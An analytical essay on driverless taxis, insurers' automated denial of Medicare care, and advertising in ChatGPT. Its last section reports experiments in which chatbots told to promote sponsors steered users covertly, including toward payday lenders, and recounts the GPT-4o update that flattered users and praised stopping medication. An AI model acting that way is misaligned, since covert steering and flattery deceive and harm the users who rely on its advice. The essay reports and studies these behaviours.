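The worst service failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they did so thousands of times that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote agents, and so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind. Cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo later reported having 43 cars per agent. At that ratio, agents can't keep up if cars need help more than 2.3% of the time on average.

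Human drivers make more mistakes than Waymo's cars, but they mostly make them separately. Waymo's cars can fail together because they run the same software and depend on the same staff, so an average over 271 million miles is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. An earthquake would be a harder test than a power cut, because fire engines would need the same streets as the cars.

Waymo's cars also record the streets around them, including people who have never used the service. Police in California and Arizona have obtained footage to investigate crimes, and it has helped them find hit-and-run drivers. But a private company now keeps video of public streets, and passers-by have no easy way to refuse being filmed. Nobody can put a sensible dollar figure on this loss of privacy, which is a good reason for the law to set rules on police access and deletion.

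### Fares and who keeps the savings

Passengers have so far gained little from driverless taxis, though removing the driver ought to make rides cheaper. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, checked about 94,000 rides in the San Francisco area around the end of 2025. Waymo charged $19.69 on average, Uber $17.47 and Lyft $15.47. Obi also found that Uber and Lyft cars usually arrived sooner. Waymo's price gap with Uber had narrowed since the spring, when Waymo charged $20.43 and Uber $15.58. With a 15% tip, the average Uber ride now costs more than the average Waymo ride.

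People who pay extra presumably get something for it, such as quiet, privacy or a feeling of safety. Some disabled riders gain much more. The Epilepsy Foundation Texas and the National Federation of the Blind of Texas both praised the service in Waymo announcements. The announcements were promotional, but the benefit is easy to believe, since human drivers sometimes refuse to carry guide dogs. The US Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025.

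An invented ride shows where the savings could go.

| | Human driver | Driverless, same fare | Driverless, lower fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | $18 | $18 | $13 |
| Car, energy and insurance | $5 | $7 | $7 |
| Support staff | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Driver's earnings | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Company keeps | $4 | $9 | $4 |

Removing the driver saves $5 after the extra cost of sensors and support staff. The company keeps all of it if the fare stays the same, and passengers get it at the lower fare. In both cases the driver loses $8 but might earn $6 elsewhere in the same time, which would leave a net loss of $2. The company extracts value in the middle column because $2 of its gain comes from the driver. In the last column it gains nothing at the driver's expense, though the driver loses just as much.

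The calculation should also include the safety benefit. Waymo avoids about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, or one for roughly every 65,000 five-mile rides. If an injury crash costs the people involved $200,000 on average, avoiding these crashes is worth about $3 a ride. That is more than the driver loses in the example, so the change would create value overall even if the company kept the whole $5.

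Waymo probably has no such savings to keep yet. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's accounts separately, but the group of experimental businesses that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024. In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Investors wouldn't pay that much unless they expected Waymo to eventually keep a good part of the share of fares that now goes to drivers. Competition could prevent that. Passengers can compare fares in seconds, so lock-in is weak, and competition from human drivers limits what Waymo can charge. If most of those drivers leave, that limit will matter less, and fares could rise again in a city with only one driverless company. This would be the sequence Doctorow expects of platforms, though it hasn't happened so far.

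Most drivers are contractors, so their losses are hard to see. They aren't laid off, but they wait longer between passengers, earn less an hour and eventually stop driving. If each of Waymo's 400,000 or so weekly rides in early 2026 had replaced one that paid a driver $8, drivers would have lost $3.2 million a week. The true figure is lower, because some passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or stayed at home. To measure the loss, cities that license driverless taxis could ask Uber and Lyft for drivers' hourly earnings before and after Waymo arrives.

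### What the slow arrival of driverless cars shows about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as evidence for their view that AI will spread slowly. Engineers have worked on driverless cars for more than two decades, and the need for safety delayed the cars even when the technology looked impressive. They argue that if a well-funded industry needed that long for one task most adults can learn, AI is unlikely to transform medicine or law in a few years.

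Waymo's managers agree, at least about driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that recent advances in AI offer no shortcut. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo tried this and found it wasn't safe enough at the scale at which it operates. Thirumalai said that even the best models still make things up, and that a car can't go back and correct a mistake. He may be right even though, as Axios notes, the safety standards Waymo wants the whole industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a big head start in testing and driving data.

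Kalra and Paddock's formula helps to explain why driving took so long, and it works for other tasks:

trials needed without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

Showing that driverless cars keep road deaths acceptably low takes hundreds of millions of miles, which the cars have to drive at the speed of traffic. Simulation helps, but regulators and passengers want evidence from real roads. A program that writes software needs far less testing. Its user can accept one bad change in 100, because tests catch most of them and the user can undo the rest. Checking that the program meets that standard takes about 300 trials, which a company can run at the same time and finish within an hour. People who expect fast progress in software and AI research are therefore not ignoring the lesson of driverless cars, because the need for slow testing that delayed the cars is mostly absent in those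 fields.

A mistake in a payment system or a hospital's records can be as hard to undo as a collision, and careful owners will test such systems for years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for those uses, but it depends on somebody enforcing that care. Waymo needs permits, reports its crashes and can lose lawsuits. A laboratory that runs a powerful system internally faces few of these checks, and people who fear loss of control worry about that stage, before any customer has bought the product.

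Driving also shows a gap between doing a task usually and doing it reliably. A blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars in 2015, five years before the public service opened in Phoenix. Companies can't run a taxi service that fails on one trip in a hundred, so this gap delays useful products. It protects less against accidents or misuse, because a system can cause harm even if it does something dangerous only one time in a hundred.

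Driverless cars did arrive, so both the people who said they never would and those who promised them by 2020 were wrong. Waymo's service grew quickly once it worked, and its cars drove more than a third of all their rider-only miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace they cover about 200 million miles a year, but Americans drive more than 3 trillion, so Waymo's cars drive less than one mile in 10,000. They also can't yet go everywhere, and IIHS notes that no car can drive itself in all conditions.

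Neither side can use one technology to show how fast AI in general will advance. Newer companies such as Wayve and Waabi offer a better test of whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about driving. If either company matches Waymo's injury rate within a few years of its first driverless ride, general progress in AI will have shortened a process that many people thought could be completed only by driving more miles. If they need another decade, the limit is proving safety on the road, which better models do little to speed up.

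## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and automated denial of care

When a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, the mistake is often discovered only if the patient appeals. The best-known dispute about AI and such refusals concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per person. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but it has more of that sum left when it pays for less care. The insurer can require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get its approval before treating the patient.

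Insurers can save the most on post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that people need after a hospital stay for a condition such as a stroke or a broken hip. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907.

### What nH Predict does

nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much post-acute care the patient will need. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The program projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

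An estimate like this can help a hospital plan, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to stop paying. If half of similar patients needed longer than the estimate, an insurer that stopped paying on the estimated day would cut off about half its patients too early, even though the program was right on average.

### The lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth, and other patients later joined them. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its predictions. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that each time UnitedHealth loses an appeal it promptly issues another denial, until the patient gives up. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their complaint that they had to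 pay for the remaining care themselves or go without it.

UnitedHealth told the court in 2024 that it did not use nH Predict at all. A spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary that owns naviHealth, made the narrower claim that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. One section of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) is titled "Care Coordinators' Use of nH Predict". The dispute now seems to be about how much employees relied on the tool's estimates.

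In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Tunheim dismissed the other five claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law. The surviving claims rest on the insurance contract, which promised that UnitedHealthcare's clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate, by showing that UnitedHealthcare used it in place of the staff's judgment. Patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before suing, but Tunheim waived this requirement because the alleged cycle of repeated denials would have made the process pointless.

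The two sides have since fought mostly over documents. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories. In August UnitedHealth asked to amend its answer to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al., 2026), which says they want compensation for a "price premium", the extra that members paid for insurance worth less than the company had promised. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members, or whether nH Predict had cut off anyone's care.

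### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published the report in October 2024. They had obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (the group's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care had risen steeply, although its overall denial rate had barely changed.

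| Requests that UnitedHealthcare denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

2022 was also the first full year in which naviHealth managed post-acute care for the company's Medicare Advantage members.

Some of the documents concern software other than nH Predict. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. The minutes of a company committee recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes attributed the increase to evidence against treatment that earlier reviewers had missed. If that was true, the model helped staff correct mistaken approvals. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

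In December 2022 a UnitedHealth working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. Its stated goal was to make the correct decision early. An insurer could use such predictions to fix mistakes before they harmed patients, or it could review cases carefully only when the patient was likely to appeal. The investigators suspected the second use, but the emails they quote are consistent with either.

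The Senate subcommittee did not establish that software caused the rise in denials. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its algorithm, and the government had relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, which makes the years harder to compare. The denial rates also cover requests to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is largely about when payment stopped. A company presentation from 2022 described an employee completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

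The most relevant numbers for judging nH Predict would be how often UnitedHealth ended payment for a stay and how often it had to reverse that decision. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked all three insurers for such numbers in the summer of 2026, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. They also asked how many patients who won an appeal then received another notice ending their coverage, which would test the claim about repeated denials.

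### Why wrong denials can pay

A wrong denial can pay for the same reason as Air Canada's wrong advice, since the insurer has to cover the treatment only if the patient appeals and wins. If a is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal, and r is the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

share of the money the insurer keeps = 1 − a × r

The lawsuit's 90% is an allegation about r. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, gives official figures for a from June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review of 19 insurers. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals to pay for a skilled nursing facility, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. The health-policy organisation KFF gives the figures for more intensive care in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization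 Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and for all services in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Figures used | Appeal (a) | Succeed (r) | Insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit's success rate, official nursing-facility appeal rate | 18% | 90% | 84% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 83% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 87% |
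| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 87% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 91% |

Even if every appeal about a nursing facility succeeded, the insurer would keep 82% of the money, because so few people appeal.

The table uses the same appeal and success rates for wrongly denied patients as for everyone else who is denied. Wrongly denied patients probably appeal and win more often, since they have better cases. If half of them appealed and all of those won, the insurer would keep half of what it saved by denying them. The calculation also leaves out the cost of handling appeals and of treating patients who return to hospital because they went home too early. The second cost gives insurers a real reason to approve care that patients need.

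An insurer that replaces an average nursing-facility stay with a month of home visits saves about $12,700 at 2022 prices. If denials are appealed and overturned at the June 2024 rates, it keeps an average of about $10,600 per wrong denial. To remove that profit, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $62,000 for each denial overturned on appeal, which would be harsh when the only fault was a missing document.

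Missing documents are one reason why a 95% reversal rate doesn't mean that 95% of denials are wrong. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' official quality ratings, because a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the rating. An earlier audit by the inspector general gives better evidence of the error rate. It re-examined a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. If the same share of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year.

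Even patients who win an appeal get care later. A denial delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average, according to KFF. Competition does little to prevent these delays, because people usually need post-acute care after a fall or stroke they could not foresee when they chose an insurer.

### Software and older incentives

Insurers had reason to refuse expensive care long before they had AI. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient care saved it more than $660 million in 2018, three years before it introduced an AI tool to cut spending on nursing facilities. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions for its human reviewers. Senate investigators could not tell how much Humana automated its denials.

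The inspector general's figures also suggest that denial rates depend more on the insurer than on the contractor. naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Rates at individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%. These comparisons are only a rough guide to the effect of software, because the other reviewers may also have used AI and naviHealth may have received different cases.

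Denial rates can mislead when some insurers require approval more often than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana denied 5.8%, but Humana handled 2.2 requests per member and UnitedHealth handled 1.0. Both therefore denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

Software does change what an insurer can afford to check. Reviewing a treatment pays when:

share of requests denied × saving per denial > cost of a review

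Suppose an insurer denies 5% of the requests it reviews. If each review costs $40, reviewing saves money only on treatments that cost more than $800. If software cuts the cost of a review to $4, reviewing saves money on any treatment over $80, so the insurer has an incentive to review requests from far more patients. CVS may be an example. The number of post-acute requests it reviewed grew by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while its membership grew by about 40%. In 2022, CVS shelved a plan to require fewer approvals because the change would have sacrificed too much in savings.

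The fixed payment explains why insurers want to deny care, and software helps them do it more cheaply. The published evidence does not show how many of the extra denials are due to each.

### The WISeR trial

In January 2026 the government began testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

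Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the programme as paying the companies "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care". This wording excludes rewards for refusing necessary care, but somebody has to judge which care is necessary. If nobody checks the denials that patients don't appeal, a contractor could earn as much from a wrong denial as from a right one. Appeals may be rare. In 2022 people appealed only 6.4% of denials under traditional Medicare's existing prior authorization rules, and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, the formula above implies that 98% of the averted spending would stay averted.

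Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* describes several safeguards in the trial. Medicare's coverage rules stay the same, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The trial excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. Doctors can treat patients without requesting approval first and have the claim reviewed afterward, though they then risk not being paid. Doctors whose requests are nearly always approved may later be exempt.

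The government's case rests heavily on skin substitutes. Average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and they made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the services in the trial. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, told an interviewer the aim was to protect patients from care that "some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". An earlier prior authorization program, for routine ambulance journeys, saved Medicare about $650 million over four years and met the government's conditions for extending it nationwide. But a lower price for skin substitutes might save much of the money without delaying other treatments, such as back injections.

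The trial started badly. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because nobody had told him in advance that he needed approval. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu (2026) reports that doctors in Washington told the Seattle Times they now spend more time on requests and appeals while patients wait in pain. The Medicare agency ordered the Washington contractor to submit a plan for meeting its deadlines, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the trial.

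Critics also doubt that the clinician is much of a safeguard. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes their worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, especially under a heavy workload. A clinician who defers in this way would resemble the writer Doctorow called an accountability sink.

The first independent results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the trial and during its first six months. Relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services that needed approval fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so the trial very probably caused the fall. Neprash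 said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been late, given the delays. Researchers could learn more by checking whether patients in the six states later had more emergency visits or took more painkillers.

### The case for automated review

The best argument for automation is that most requests should be approved quickly. Insurers approved more than 90% of Medicare Advantage requests in full in 2024. If software approved those immediately, most patients would not have to wait. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the median response time for an ordinary request in 2025 at about one day and attributes that speed partly to technology. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, another program that pointed reviewers to the relevant evidence saved six to ten minutes per request.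 Across 53 million requests a year, that would save 5 to 9 million hours of work.

Some denials also do patients no harm, or spare them a useless procedure. The Senate subcommittee itself cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than traditional Medicare patients and did as well or better, though the data are from 2018 or earlier. Software that finds a good medical reason not to operate helps the patient as well as the insurer.

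Letting software approve requests but never refuse them is a sensible compromise, but it protects patients only if somebody checks the human reviewers' decisions. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology works this way. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials and the company estimated that only 62% of requests there passed at the first attempt. Human reviewers decide whether the remaining patients get care. They know that the software did not approve these requests, and they may have little time to disagree with it.

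The inspector general's audit of 2019 denials could be a model for yearly reviews. Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of each insurer's and contractor's denials, including those that nobody appealed, and Medicare could base payments on the results. A company would then lose money on a wrong denial even if the patient never complained.

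## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertising could give the company a reason to let the chatbot give worse advice, much as Medicare's fixed payments give insurers a reason to refuse care.

### From "last resort" to $1 billion a year

In 2024 Sam Altman told a Harvard audience that he hated ads, found mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling", and saw them as a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). He also liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers weren't influencing the answers. He later spoke more favorably of ads, and Search Engine Land quotes him as saying he loved Instagram's because they had shown him things he would never have found otherwise.

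OpenAI's finances explain much of the change. Internal documents projected that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Altman wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at Davos that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

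The ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalisation, and not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. Its rules prohibit showing ads to users it believes are under 18 or near topics such as health and politics.

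OpenAI has greatly expanded its advertising within those rules. In January it planned to choose ads based on the current conversation and show them below the answer. When the test began on 9 February, the system also used past chats and earlier reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October a language model was inferring what a user wanted from several messages and running an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). In November ads began to appear while ChatGPT was making an image. One user got an ad for pet food although his conversation had nothing to do with pets, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Businesses in the United States and some other countries can now also sponsor their own agents, which customers can ask about products.

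Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and mocked OpenAI in commercials during the Super Bowl. The commercials showed an adviser interrupting advice to sell something, which OpenAI's rules forbid. Google had no ads in its Gemini chatbot when OpenAI's test began, but it didn't rule them out, and it already sold ads in the AI summaries on its search page.

By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is less than a dollar a year per user. A quarter's ads at that rate would cover about 2% of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, which was $10.9 billion according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. In October OpenAI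 said that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service and that it was available in 89 countries.

OpenAI could earn more by showing more ads, since fewer than half of eligible users see any, even in its most established markets. It could also make each ad more effective. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze in which 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% from Google's search ads. ChatGPT's ads may be easy to ignore because they sit apart from the answer. If so, OpenAI's rules requiring that separation cost it money, and will cost it more as the business grows.

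### The stages of enshittification

Doctorow uses Facebook to illustrate how a platform declines. In the first stage, a platform spends its investors' money to attract users. Facebook promised not to spy on people and showed them what their friends posted. Once their friends had joined, leaving became hard because each person would have had to persuade the others to move.

In the second stage, the platform treats its users worse to benefit its business customers. Facebook collected its users' data, sold cheap, precisely targeted advertising, and showed people publishers' articles they hadn't asked for. The businesses came to depend on this audience. In the third stage, Facebook charged these businesses more for less, and publishers had to pay to reach readers who had chosen to follow them. Doctorow adds in *An Audacious Plan to Halt the Internet's Enshittification* that the platforms then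 die, although Facebook still operates.

The economist Belleflamme, in *"Enshittification", Explained*, thinks the first stage fits platform economics well but calls the rest "a questionable sequel". A platform that drives users away has less to sell to advertisers, so it may settle at a level of advertising that users dislike but tolerate, as television did for decades. It is therefore better to check whether a platform is following the sequence than to assume it will.

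### Attention rents

*Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2023), by Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, explains how a platform profits in the later stages. People can't inspect every product or article, so they rely on the platform's ranking and mostly choose from the top. At first the platform ranks by what is most useful, which earns their trust. It can then put paid results in the best places, and many people will keep choosing from the top out of habit. The platform earns a rent, meaning income beyond what it could get if users and sellers had good alternatives. Users end up making worse choices, and sellers pay for visibility they used to get free.

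The extra income from steering depends on how many choices it changes:

platform's gain per shopper = rise in the share choosing the sponsored product × commission per sale

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a suitcase. One suitcase costs $80, and an equally good one costs $110 but earns the chatbot's owner $20 per sale. If the chatbot steers 300 buyers to the more expensive suitcase, the owner gains $6,000, the buyers lose $9,000, and the maker of the cheaper suitcase loses 300 sales. This is extraction in the same sense as the hidden refund. If the sponsored suitcase were better value, the same steering could create value, which is OpenAI's argument for relevant ads.

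### Experiments on sponsored answers

A chatbot can change that many choices, at least for cheap books. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. It marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows how well people could identify the sponsored books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

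| Arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade had a much larger effect. Models praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely linked to disparaging the others, either by adding doubts and warnings or by describing them in a few flat words.

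The labels did not clearly help. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance or to a modest benefit, and the comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labels in a second study about two weeks later.

Participants could keep the book or take a dollar, and persuaded participants kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people may have lost little, since many novels are good enough for casual reading. The experiment can't show how well the same methods would sell a mortgage, where people have more to lose and more reason to check.

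In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a sponsor's interest clearly conflicts with the user's. They told 23 models to act as a travel site's assistant and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

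In a harsher test, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 promoted the lenders 71% of the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. They recommended the expensive flight less often, in about half of the trials. Technical faults can badly distort such measurements. Maier and colleagues first got a rate of 4.7% for the flights because the model grading the answers had run out of space before giving its verdict.

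All these models were following instructions to promote something, and OpenAI says it gives ChatGPT no such instructions. The experiments therefore show what a company could do by changing a few lines of text. Nobody seems to have published evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has already made ChatGPT's answers worse by training it on what users liked, with no advertiser involved. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and congratulated people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

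In May 2025, OpenAI published an explanation that focused on the rewards used in training. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new score favoured flattery. Together with other changes, it also weakened the score that had limited flattery. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial preferred it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

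The GPT-4o episode casts doubt on OpenAI's main evidence that its ads do no harm. In March 2026 OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few users dismissed the ads. But users' approval failed to reveal the fault in GPT-4o, and it would probably fail to reveal hidden steering too. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who used a chatbot that was persuading them were more satisfied than people who used the search page, and only 22% of those in the basic persuasion group noticed any bias. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with or without ads in its answers. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but called the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

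OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery within days, but flattery is easy to recognise, and thousands of people could post examples of it. A user who gets one plausible recommendation for a suitcase can't tell from it whether advertising influenced the answer, so they have no example to post.

### The four restraints

In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Doctorow (2024) credits four constraints, rather than better character, with stopping the executives of early internet companies from behaving worse. The constraints are competition, regulation, self-help (users' ability to modify a product or escape its worst features), and workers who refuse to build what they think is harmful.

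Competition is the strongest of these for ChatGPT. Anyone can ask Claude or Gemini the same question within a minute, without needing their friends to switch too. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading closed ones. A firm that has never trained a model can therefore offer a fairly good chatbot without ads. Running one also keeps getting cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024.

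Lock-in could still grow. ChatGPT's memory of past chats makes its answers more useful but also makes leaving harder, since a new chatbot would lack details such as the user's job, allergies or half-finished projects. Users can export their data, but few will bother over one annoying ad. Cheap models also don't guarantee a free service without advertising, because their operators still have expenses to cover. If every large chatbot carried ads, users would have to choose one with ads or pay to avoid them.

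American law already bans deceptive advertising, and Wu and colleagues argue that a chatbot that hid a sponsorship might break it. The law works best when there is a particular product to label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes influence that is harder to police. A user who complains of tiredness might hear about vitamin deficiency rather than sleep because supplement makers have paid for that emphasis. Every sentence could be true, and with no brand named, there would be nothing to mark as sponsored. To prove that the answer had been influenced, a regulator would need OpenAI's instructions and records, or would have to compare many answers.

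Users can defend themselves well if they suspect a problem. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the rate of recommending the expensive flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. However, most people don't notice steering, so they have no reason to ask for a table. A browser extension can hide an ad that sits in its own box, though this is much harder to do in a phone app. An extension can't remove a bias that runs through the answer itself. Keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI promises to do, therefore also preserves users' ability to block them.

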